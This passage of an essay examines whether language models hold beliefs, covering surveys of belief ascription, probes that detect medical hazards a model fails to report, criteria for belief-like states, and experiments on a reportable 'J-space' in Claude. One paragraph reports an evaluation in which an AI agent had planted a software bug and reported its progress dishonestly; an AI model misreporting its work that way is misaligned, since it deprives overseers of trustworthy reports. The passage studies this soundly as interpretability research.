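Distinguishing occurrent from standing belief doesn't help much with Karen, who isn't in a panic and always rejects the sun-centred view. Buckwalter and colleagues therefore draw another distinction. Someone has a *thin* belief if they just store something as information and take it to be true. A *thick* belief also involves something such as emotional commitment, open endorsement or active support. They imagine Michael, a politician who can give every argument for helping the poor but does nothing to support an important aid bill, although he would lose almost nothing by supporting it. They feel torn about whether he believes that the bill matters, and suggest that he believes it thinly but not thickly. Either kind of belief can be occurrent or standing.

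They divided 329 people into three groups. The first read Karen's original story, and 11% said that she believes the earth revolves around the sun. The second read a version in which she also tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence, and 61% said that she believes it. The third read the original story but was asked whether "at least on some level" Karen *thinks* that the earth revolves around the sun, and 66% said yes. In the first group, 37% said that she knew it but did not believe it, compared with 12% in the third.

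The second group's answers show little, because Karen now sounds like someone who has changed her mind. The third group's answers are more informative, because the story was the same. But the phrase "at least on some level" also makes people more willing to say that someone knows something. In the third group, 47% said that Karen knows that the earth revolves around the sun. When the researchers asked 64 other people whether she knows it "at least on some level", 80% said yes. Some of the increase in belief ascriptions may therefore come from the phrase itself rather than from people switching to a second notion of belief.

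Adding "at least on some level" doesn't make people agree with every claim about what someone thinks. In another story, Sloan has skipped every astronomy class and picks the right value for the gravitational constant at random. Only 28% said that at least on some level he thinks it is the best answer, compared with 23% who said that he believes it.

The following table shows how much the wording and order of the questions affected the answers. Each percentage is the share of people who said yes.

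| Character | Question | Yes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | Did she believe it? | 37% | Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel |
| Kate | Did she think it? | 77% | Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel |
| Kate | Did she believe it? (after a question about Dave) | 58% | Rose and Schaffer |
| Kate | Did she still believe it, in the sense of holding the information? | 74% | Rose and Schaffer |
| Karen | Does she believe it? | 11% | Buckwalter and colleagues |
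| Karen | At least on some level, does she think it? | 66% | Buckwalter and colleagues |
| Cassie | Does she believe it? | 48% | Buckwalter and colleagues |
| Cassie | At least on some level, does she think it? | 70% | Buckwalter and colleagues |

People aren't always more willing to say that someone "thinks" something than that they "believe" it. For Jamie, Juliet and Ben together, 39% said that the character thought it and 34% said that the character believed it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that in Kate's case some people took "think" to mean something like "guess".

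The differences also appeared when Buckwalter and colleagues asked the same people both belief questions about Karen. In this group, 52% said that on some level she thinks the earth revolves around the sun, but only 20% said that she believes it, so at least 32% gave different answers to the two questions.

### What people might say about the silent model

None of these studies involved a language model, let alone one with information that it doesn't state. The surveys about chatbots that Shevlin (2026) describes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* measured whether people think the systems are conscious, which is a different question, since someone could think that a chatbot feels nothing but knows that Paris is the capital of France. Shevlin also warns that people often ascribe mental states playfully, without meaning it literally. A survey about the lithium case would have to test whether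 people who say "the model knew" are making a considered judgment or just speaking loosely, like a driver who says that the car doesn't want to start.

Of the characters in these stories, Ben is most like the silent model, because he has the relevant information and doesn't use it when he needs it. His case suggests that people would be somewhat more willing to say that the model knew about the danger than that it believed there was one. But Ben had understood that the bridge was closed and had planned another route, whereas the model may never have put lithium and ibuprofen together. If it didn't, it is more like someone who hasn't yet worked out whether 112 is divisible by 3, and none of these surveys included such a person. Kate is a worse match, because she did write down the right answer. People might also be more likely to say "knew" if they blamed the model for putting a user at risk,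 as they may have done with Juliet.

A majority verdict wouldn't settle which theory of belief is right. Either 11% or 66% of people ascribe the belief in the same story about Karen, depending on the question. A researcher could probably shift the answers about the lithium case in the same way. If the question was whether the model "held the information, even if it didn't use it", a yes would only repeat the probe result. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel don't expect surveys to settle philosophical disputes in general. They wanted to show that Radford's judgment isn't unusual, so that defenders of the entailment thesis would have to argue for that thesis.

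Both main theories are also compatible with these answers. A representationalist can say that the 66% recognised a stored content in Karen, and a dispositionalist can say that they recognised part of a believer's profile. Buckwalter and colleagues suggest that both theories could be partly right, since thin beliefs might be representations that are either present or absent, while thick beliefs come in degrees. In the lithium case, a probe would then bear on whether the model has a thin belief. To find out whether it has anything like a thick belief, a researcher would have to look at whether it endorses the warning and acts on it.

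## Probing experiments: hazards a model encodes and does not report

A probe is evidence of even a thin belief only if it measures what the researcher thinks it measures. In the published experiment closest to the lithium case, by Basu and colleagues, a probe detected hazards almost perfectly while the model's answers missed many of them. They describe this as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. Whether "knows" is the right word depends on how they measured each, and what else could have produced the high probe score.

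### How the probe works and how to read its score

Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the model they probed, has 28 layers and represents each token at each layer as a list of 3,584 numbers. For each of their 400 cases, the researchers averaged these lists over the whole input, which left one list per layer. They then fitted a probe at each layer to predict whether doctors had labelled the case a hazard. It computes the same kind of weighted sum as the probe in the lithium case, and then turns the total into a probability:

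P(hazard) = σ(**w**·**a** + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here **a** is the averaged list of activations. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

A probe with 3,584 weights can fit almost any labelling of 400 cases, even a random one. The researchers therefore scored the probe only on held-out cases. They split the cases into five parts, fitted the probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and rotated until every case had been tested.

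They report the results as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best probe, at layer 23, reached 0.982, so it would score the hazard higher in about 98 of 100 such pairs. An AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe that gave every hazard a probability of 3% and every harmless case 2% would still score 1.

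### What the model reported

A physician on the research team wrote half of the cases as short vignettes for the study. The other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled every case, 144 as hazards and 256 as harmless.

The prompt described the model as a triage assistant, included a patient's message shared by a care coordinator, and instructed the model to state whether the message contained a hazard and what to do about it. This is a much more direct question than the one about a sprained ankle. A program searched the model's free-text answers for phrases such as "call 911", "call your doctor" and "same day". By that count, Qwen reported 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised a false alarm in 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

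The program undercounted the hazards that the model reported. Because the prompt put the model in conversation with a care coordinator, the model often recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the program's list of phrases. A more flexible search raised the count to 105 of 144, or 73%. This search probably also found more false alarms, as it did for a second model in the study, where they rose from 78 to 85. But the model had reported, in the third person, at least 40 of the 79 hazards that the program had counted as unreported.

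### Putting both sides on one scale

The headline gap of 53 percentage points is an AUROC of 98.2% minus a sensitivity (the share of hazards that the model reported) of 45.1%. The subtraction doesn't make sense, because a model with the same AUROC that told every patient to call an ambulance would have a sensitivity of 100%, and the result would imply that it encoded slightly less than it reported.

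We can compute an AUROC for the model's answers by treating "flagged" as a high score and "not flagged" as a low one. The model flagged 45.1% of hazards and correctly left 84.4% of harmless cases unflagged. Given a random hazard and a random harmless case, it flags only the hazard with probability 0.451 × 0.844 = 0.381. It treats both alike with probability 0.451 × 0.156 + 0.549 × 0.844 = 0.534, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.381 + 0.267 = 0.648, about 33 points below the probe's. The probe was also more accurate, classifying 96% of cases correctly, compared with 70% for the model's answers and 64% for calling every case harmless.

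A gap like this can also arise without concealment if the model has a high threshold for reporting hazards. Someone who thinks a missed emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary referral should refer a patient whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + *r*). This threshold is 50% when *r* = 1 and about 9% when *r* = 10. Two doctors who agree that a patient has a 20% chance of an emergency can therefore give different advice without disagreeing about any fact.

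Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found that a high bar for referral explains much of a well-known failure by ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. In an earlier test, the service had recognised only about 48% of emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. Yamin and colleagues gave the same cases to several models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The stated probabilities had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The high bar doesn't explain the whole failure, because the service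 also caught fewer emergencies than a cutoff on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would catch at the same rate of false alarms.

In a theory of belief, the model's goals explain this kind of omission. The model can state the risk when asked, and would act on it if it weighed the harms differently.

A high threshold for reporting hazards doesn't explain Qwen's omissions, however. Qwen raised false alarms on 16% of harmless cases. At that same rate, ranking the 400 cases by the probe's score would catch at least 88% of the hazards, because catching fewer would put the probe's AUROC below its actual 0.982. Qwen caught 45%, or 73% by the more flexible search. A cautious speaker with the probe's information would not miss that many hazards while raising that many false alarms.

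Models newer than Qwen 2.5 show a milder version of the problem, in which the omitted information is visible in the written reasoning. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested decisions about cancer treatment and found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision left it out. However, a model can mention the correct step without judging it to be right, just as a doctor can list the correct treatment and then wrongly reject it.

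### A clue in where the cases came from

The two halves of the case set differ in a way that could have helped the probe.

| Origin of the case | Hazards | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician for the study | 132 | 68 |
| Real patient message | 12 | 188 |

A probe that had learned only to tell invented cases from real ones would reach an AUROC of about 0.83 on this set, with no information about medicine. Of the 144 hazards, 132 (0.917) are invented, and of the 256 harmless cases, 188 (0.734) are real messages. Origin alone therefore puts a random hazard and a random harmless case in the right order with a probability of 0.917 × 0.734 = 0.673. With a probability of 0.305, both cases are invented or both are real, and a coin toss gets half of those pairs right, which adds 0.152. The same rule would classify 80% of the cases correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen's answers.

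Basu and colleagues don't report the probe's AUROC within each half, which would be the obvious check. They do report the model's answers for each half separately. On the scale used above, those answers score about 0.57 within each half, so the 0.65 for the whole set is also partly due to combining the halves.

Still, the origin of the cases can't explain all of the probe's success. The set allows 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless case, and a physician wrote both cases in 8,976 of them. If the AUROC of 0.982 covers all the cases together, the probe misordered about 680 pairs. Even if all of those were physician-written pairs, the probe would have ordered 92% of the physician-written pairs correctly, so it must have detected a difference between hazards and harmless cases in the physician's own writing. For the real messages, which are closer to what a chatbot's users would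 write, the same calculation guarantees only about 70%, and even a direct measurement would be rough because they include only 12 hazards.

The probe may have picked up something fairly shallow. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0 and never fell below 0.954, the value at layer 3. At layer 0, the activations still mostly reflect individual words, so averaging them over the whole message comes close to counting its words. If hazardous vignettes tend to contain words like "overdose" and harmless ones words like "refill", word counts would do much to distinguish them. The paper doesn't compare the probe with a classifier that only counts words. Such a classifier might find most of the same information in the message itself, which has no beliefs, so the probe's success alone doesn't show that the model believes there is a danger.

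The probe's result also depended partly on the physicians' labels, which used "hazard" broadly. Only 9 of the 144 hazards were drug interactions and 7 were unsuitable over-the-counter medicines, the kinds most like the lithium case, while 21 were about privacy and 16 about keeping to a prescription. It would be surprising if a small model had one internal state for both an overdose and a breach of confidentiality. A linear probe can work without one by giving some weight to signs of pregnancy, some to drug names and some to signs of a third party asking for records. The probe would then have learned the grouping from the physicians' labels rather than found it in the model.

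*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a stricter design to probe an AI agent's activations for signs that its current attempt at a task will fail. A probe could score well just by recognising hard tasks, so the paper keeps all attempts at one task on the same side of the split and calculates the AUROC within tasks. It also repeats the procedure with shuffled labels and with pure noise, where a sound method should find nothing. The hazard study would need the same controls, with cases grouped by origin instead of by task.

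### Trying to make the model report what it missed

If Qwen had the information and failed to act on it, changing its activations might get it to speak. Basu and colleagues took the 65 hazards that the model had reported, by the original count, and the 79 that it had missed. They averaged the activations for each group at layer 23 and subtracted one average from the other:

**d** = (mean of reported − mean of missed) / length of that difference

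While the model wrote its answers, the researchers added a direction **d**, multiplied by a strength α between 0.5 and 10, to the activations of the last token. As a control, they did the same with a random direction. They also tried three other methods, one of them on Steerling-8B. This model passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which researchers can turn up or down.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards it then reported | Reported hazards it then missed |
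|---|---|---|
| Qwen, direction **d**, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction **d**, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen, similar direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, 20 hazard-related features held high | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
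| Steerling-8B, random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

At strength 1, the chosen direction did no better than a random one. At strength 5, it gained a net ten hazards while the random direction lost six, so it seems to have some effect of its own. The best result came at strength 10, though 60 of the 79 misses still remained, and the researchers ran out of computing time before they could run the control at that strength.

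The row of zeros comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which should be active at once. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change to these features. But altering random features had no effect on the count either, so the change may have been too weak or never taken effect. In Steerling-8B, switching off random concepts corrected more misses than switching off the ones linked to hazards, which suggests the corrections came from general disruption.

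These experiments are a poor test of whether the model used the information the probe found, because they used **d**, which separates reported hazards from missed ones. They did not strengthen or remove the probe's direction, which separates hazards from harmless cases. The cosine between the two kinds of direction was 0.50, where 1 would mean they were the same and 0 that they were unrelated.

The results also don't show how steering affected the 256 harmless cases. A model that told everybody to call a doctor would correct all 79 misses, but we would hardly say that it had gained access to its own knowledge. The researchers also tested **d** on the same cases they had used to build it. And the model had already reported at least 40 of the "missed" hazards in the third person, so some corrections may only have changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor". Basu and colleagues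 point out that the program had the same flaw with and without steering. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves unclear how much of the difference was in reporting hazards and how much was in wording.

They also report that **d** separated reported from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814, and conclude that the model "knows that it knows" yet fails to act. A simpler explanation is that **d** tracked only the topic of each case. Steerling-8B caught 7 of 9 paediatric emergencies and none of the 10 cases about reconciling medication lists. If Qwen's results varied by topic in a similar way, such a direction would also predict which hazards Qwen reported.

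### Information a model could use and information it does use

Finding information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it, so Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probes recommends checking every probe by intervening on the model.

A model can fail to use information because it is in the wrong place. Basu and colleagues averaged activations over the whole input, so their probe could draw on any word of the message, while the model begins its answer from the activations at the last token. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found emergencies harder to detect at the token where a model picks its multiple-choice letter. They also estimated which features pushed directly towards each letter. In two of their three models, features that respond to the multiple-choice instructions made up over 91% of the direct influence, and the medical features the researchers had identified contributed nothing. Those medical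 features could still have had a large indirect influence. The multiple-choice format can't explain the omissions in the hazard study, where the model wrote freely, but a similar loss of information between reading and answering might.

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) describes a case of this kind as "representation without utilization". It tested models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, and probed Qwen2.5-7B for signs of danger. The signal was stronger in the early layers and faded in the deeper ones. But the best probe was right only 64.5% of the time, so the model may have had little information to pass on. The fading could also mean that deeper layers held the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

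A probe can also miss information that matters. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf on 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector to the activations steered the model's output even though three decoding methods, including a small neural network, failed to read the answer from the activations. So even if a probe finds no danger in the lithium conversation, information about the danger could still be affecting the model's output.

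Steering also has limits as a test, because pushing along a direction may change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how well a probe could read a piece of information at successive stages of a model's training, and whether steering towards the probe's reading changed the output. It cautions that neither measurement identifies how the unaltered model gets from information to action.

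The evidence for belief is better when a change affects several kinds of behaviour that a belief would affect. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) studied when models retract wrong answers. A probe-like measure of the model's "belief" in its answer at the time of writing predicted retraction, even where the measure differed from what the model seemed to know when asked simple factual questions. Steering the model towards disbelief made it retract more, made it more inclined to check the answer, and changed which parts of the text it attended to. Disbelief in people has a similar range of effects, so this is much closer to a belief-like role than a change in the probability of a single word.

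### Four criteria for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria for calling a state inside a model belief-like. They look inside because the usual external measures of belief work badly on models. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about them. Researchers do, however, have complete access to the numbers inside the model. The paper therefore asks whether the model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks in producing its output. It sets four conditions, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

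*Accuracy* means that the beliefs we decode should mostly be true on settled questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. This matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why models do so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this requirement to the principle of charity from Donald Davidson and David Lewis. When we interpret a speaker of an unknown language, we start by assuming that they are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

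High accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of sentences, such as being easy to verify online. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) tested a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that scored above 80% on common facts. The probe had been trained on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when sentences with "not" were added, which showed that it wasn't detecting truth.

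*Coherence* means that the decoded beliefs should fit together. A model that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and "the cup is not to the right of the dog" as false. The method should also work for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, they know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, even if they don't know which. But coherence is also too weak by itself, because the sentences that are true in some fictional world are coherent too.

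*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method should work across subjects, so that we can use a probe fitted on cities and numbers to find out what the model believes about job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is partly for our convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we could not find them systematically. They mention weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction of truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

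*Use* means that the model should rely on the state as it would on a belief when it produces text. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher alters the model's activations so that they represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the belief. The test is difficult because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write different things. The example of the silent skater raised the same problem, which is one reason why *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that reading a model's internals must rest on evidence about its behaviour.

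Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions on language models. They fitted linear probes to each layer's running activations and to individual *attention heads*, the separate units that move information between tokens. The following table compares their findings with those of the hazard study.

| Criterion | Theory it serves best | Mendozza and Søgaard | Basu and colleagues |
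|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Interpretationism | Strong in large models | High score, but no result within each half of the cases |
| Coherence | Interpretationism, and representationalism that explains thought by recombination | Moderate | No test |
| Uniformity | Representationalism with one common format for belief | Consistent direction across subjects after fitting on varied data | No test on a kind of hazard left out of the fitting |
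| Use | Functionalism and representationalism | Steering along the probe's direction reliably changes behaviour | Steering along a different direction, with weak effects |

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts, such as a "minimal" functionalism. They steered along the direction that their probe had found, which gives them a result for use that the hazard study lacks. Their result for uniformity is a little weaker than it sounds. Because they fitted the probe on varied subjects, its success shows that those subjects share a direction, but not that a probe fitted on cities alone would have found the same one. The moderate score for coherence is harder to dismiss, because some theories treat coherence as part of what makes a state a belief. Davidson, for example, thought that "beliefs" which didn't fit with any others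 would not be beliefs.

A dispositionalist doesn't directly need any of the four conditions, since they all apply to an inner state. The use condition would still interest Schwitzgebel as an explanation of why a model fits the profile of a believer. The idea that a state can meet the conditions by degrees also suits his in-between cases better than it suits a belief box, in which a representation is either present or absent.

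### Does the model know?

Accuracy is the criterion the hazard study meets best, but the fit is awkward. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to be accurate because accurate beliefs explain a model's successes. They add that if a state's errors made no difference to performance, there would be no point in calling it a belief. In the hazard study, the accurate state accompanies a failure to report the hazard. If the hazard pattern explains none of the 65 or 105 correct reports, its accuracy is only an interesting fact about the activations. If it does explain them, the model may have had the belief in those cases, but it is unclear why the same pattern wasn't enough in the others. Removing the pattern from the cases that Qwen got right would help to decide between these possibilities, but the published experiments don't include that test.

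Most of the theories don't support saying that the model knew about the hazards it failed to report. Representationalists require a belief to be available for inference and action, which a good probe score doesn't establish. For a dispositionalist, the omissions count heavily against the belief, because the prompt asked directly for hazards and the model had no instruction or habit of brevity that would explain leaving them out. An interpretationist would start from the model's answers, which on a common scale are not much better than chance within each half of the cases. Only a very thin notion of belief, which requires just that information be stored in some readable form, would justify saying the model knew, and a tally of words would nearly meet that standard too.

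In the lithium case, the criteria rule out several probe results that would not show that the model represents the danger. A researcher could write pairs of conversations that differ in a few words: "I take lithium" and "I stopped taking lithium last year", or "I take lithium" and "my brother takes lithium". A pattern that responds to two drug names would be equally strong in both conversations, while one that represents a danger to the user should nearly vanish in the second. To test uniformity, the researcher could fit the probe without any lithium conversations and check whether it still detects the danger in them. To test for use, they would remove the pattern, as in the experiments described earlier, and also strengthen it in conversations about harmless combinations. If warnings appeared there as readily as in the dangerous cases, the pattern would be a general trigger for cautious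 language rather than a representation of the danger.

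## Experiments on which internal states a model can report and reason with

A probe can detect information about a danger in a model's activations even if the model isn't using it. An occurrent belief has to be active in someone's current thinking. When a colleague walks in wearing a plaid tie and Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, he can say so, draw conclusions from it and decline to borrow the tie. If a language model has anything like an occurrent belief, it should be an active state that the model can also report and reason with. Schwitzgebel, who denies that there are occurrent beliefs, could call such a state a judgment.

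In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Claude, which is made by their employer, Anthropic. They started from *global workspace theory*, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain's specialised systems mostly work separately, and a person becomes aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of those systems can read. The experiments test only what information a model can report and use, which is the part of the theory relevant to occurrent belief. The researchers take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

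### The Jacobian lens

The researchers wanted to know, for each word in the model's vocabulary, which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to say that word, either now or later. If we slightly change the activations at one token and one layer, the activations at the final layer also change a little, both at that token and at later ones. For small changes the effect is proportional to the cause, and a table of numbers called a *Jacobian* records the proportions. The researchers computed this table at many positions in 1,000 texts and averaged the results:

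J_ℓ = average of ∂**a**_final / ∂**a**_ℓ

Here **a**_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and **a**_final is the list at the last layer. To read a particular state, they apply J_ℓ to it, rescale the result, and use the model's own last step, a matrix U, to convert it into a score for each word:

word scores = U · norm(J_ℓ **a**_ℓ)

The method, called the *Jacobian lens*, takes the highest-scoring words as its readout. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples, and it relies on how a state affects the model's output rather than on what the state correlates with.

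A pattern might raise the probability of "kidney" in one text just because that text is about beans. Averaging over a thousand texts mostly cancels out such accidents and leaves the pattern's general tendency to make the model output "kidney". The lens therefore identifies a currently active state by what it would tend to make the model output on other occasions.

Each word has its own direction at each layer. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be made by adding together positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the researchers studied most, the J-space accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. The readouts made sense only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readouts were mostly noise, and later ones mostly showed the next word.

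### What the model can do with these states

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model can report the contents of the J-space, bring them up on instruction, reason with them, and use the same content for many purposes. They also tested whether routine processing works without those contents.

To test what the model could report, the researchers told it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby". They then split the model's whole pattern for a concept into a J-space part, which accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength did this in only 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also held the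 J-space part fixed.

The model can also have such a state without expressing it right away. When the researchers added the "lightning" direction while the model was reading a question about implanted thoughts, the model named lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it had to say what it had detected.

In a test of control, the model was asked to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", while the model wrote only the sentence.

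To test reasoning, the researchers used two-hop questions like those discussed earlier. The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens showed "spider" as the model processed the prompt. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state, the answer changed to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 two-hop prompts for Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence that the model takes the intermediate step in these cases.

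The evidence that the model can use one state in many ways was weaker. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent together. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model stores small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

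### One fact, with and without the J-space

The test of routine processing is the most useful for a theory of belief. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage that never names its language. The four kinds of task were to name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four.

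They then exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. This changed the model's answer about the passage's language to French and its choice of author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that named the language or required reasoning from it, but hardly affected the other two tasks.

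The experiment has a weakness, because the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still use the unaltered activations of the passage when continuing it. In a second experiment, they avoided this problem by making the swap at every token. When a text has lines of a fixed width, the model has to keep track of the line length to break the next line in the right place. The model broke the line correctly, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed its answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S".

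It is less surprising that swapping had no effect on line breaks given that there were hardly any numbers in the J-space to swap. The experiment still shows that the model can use a fact without having it in a form it can report, and can put the same fact into that form when a question requires it.

Most of us would say that the model uses the line length when it breaks lines, just as Katy used her belief that the glass is valuable when she caught it without thinking. Neither counts as "occurrent" in the narrower sense, which requires attention. By contrast, while the model continues the passage, "Spanish" is available to report but apparently has no effect on what the model writes.

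Both patterns could occur in the lithium case. "Dangerous" might be in the J-space, available for answering a follow-up question, while the model writes an ordinary ibuprofen schedule through a well-practised process that doesn't use it. Or the model might lower the daily maximum because of the lithium without having the danger in a form it could report. The lens could reveal the danger in the first pattern but would miss it in the second, where a probe might still find it.

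The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active word directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-hop questions fell, to nearly zero when the band was widest, and it did much worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. It coped better with maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate steps were then in the text.

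Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. This holds when the model can choose the answer from several options or find it in a passage it has just read. But on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce the answer itself, Sonnet 4.5 with its J-space disrupted scored well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact. Like the man who needs a list of names to remember Konstantin's, Sonnet was better at recognising an answer than at recalling one.

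A training experiment suggests that what a model would say if asked also affects what it does when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks to ask questions such as whether there were principles it should consider, and trained it only on thoughtful answers to those questions. They tested it without the questions on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had planted a software bug and had to report its progress. Training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in the J-space, and removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. Training a model to answer "Could anything here hurt the user?" might likewise make it more likely to warn lithium users who don't ask.

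### What two workspace theorists made of it

Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they agree with the main interpretation. The lens was built to find only states that the model can report, but the model could also use the same states for flexible reasoning, and it did routine work without them. Dehaene and Naccache are also struck that training produced this division without anyone designing it.

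Dehaene and Naccache's first reservation is about *ignition*. When people see a faint image near the threshold of awareness, the brain's response goes one way or the other, and the image either enters awareness or fades. They say that this remains to be fully demonstrated in the J-space. After their first draft, the Anthropic team tested the model with inputs that blended two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through, the activations settled on one country or the other. If ignition holds generally, there would usually be a definite answer to whether a thought is active, even if standing beliefs come in degrees.

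They also thought 25 active words was a lot, since people can typically hold three or four items in mind. But many of the words described the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.

Another difference is that loops of activity sustain a thought in the brain, whereas a signal passes through Claude's layers only once for each token. In the lithium case, "dangerous" might be active at the word "ibuprofen" and inactive by the first number in the schedule. The model could still retrieve it through attention, so its absence at a later token wouldn't show that the model had lost the information. Dehaene and Naccache's remaining points, that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, matter more for consciousness than for whether the model is using a proposition now.

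One experiment that they inspired suggests that these states have a use besides being reported. The model read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country this implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace layers hardly affected its ability to name France, but when it was supposed to name a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often. A model may therefore need an active state for a concept to avoid mentioning that concept.

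In their response in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors find strong evidence that some representations are privileged in this way, but want more evidence that they form a single unified workspace. Occurrent belief requires only that some representations be privileged. Harry's opinion of the tie can be occurrent whether or not it shares a workspace with everything else on his mind.

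### From "danger" to "this is dangerous"

Even if a state is available for report and reasoning, the model may not be judging anything to be true. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the lens treats the J-space as a bag of concepts. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them, which is the problem Chalmers raised about active concepts.

Several of their experiments made a concept active without any such judgment. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, "orange" appeared in its J-space, but the model wasn't judging that anything was an orange. Telling it to ignore a concept also made that concept more active than not mentioning it. After the model read just the word "shark" in a list, "whale" and "submarine" appeared in its J-space. "Toxic" might follow "lithium" by the same kind of association.

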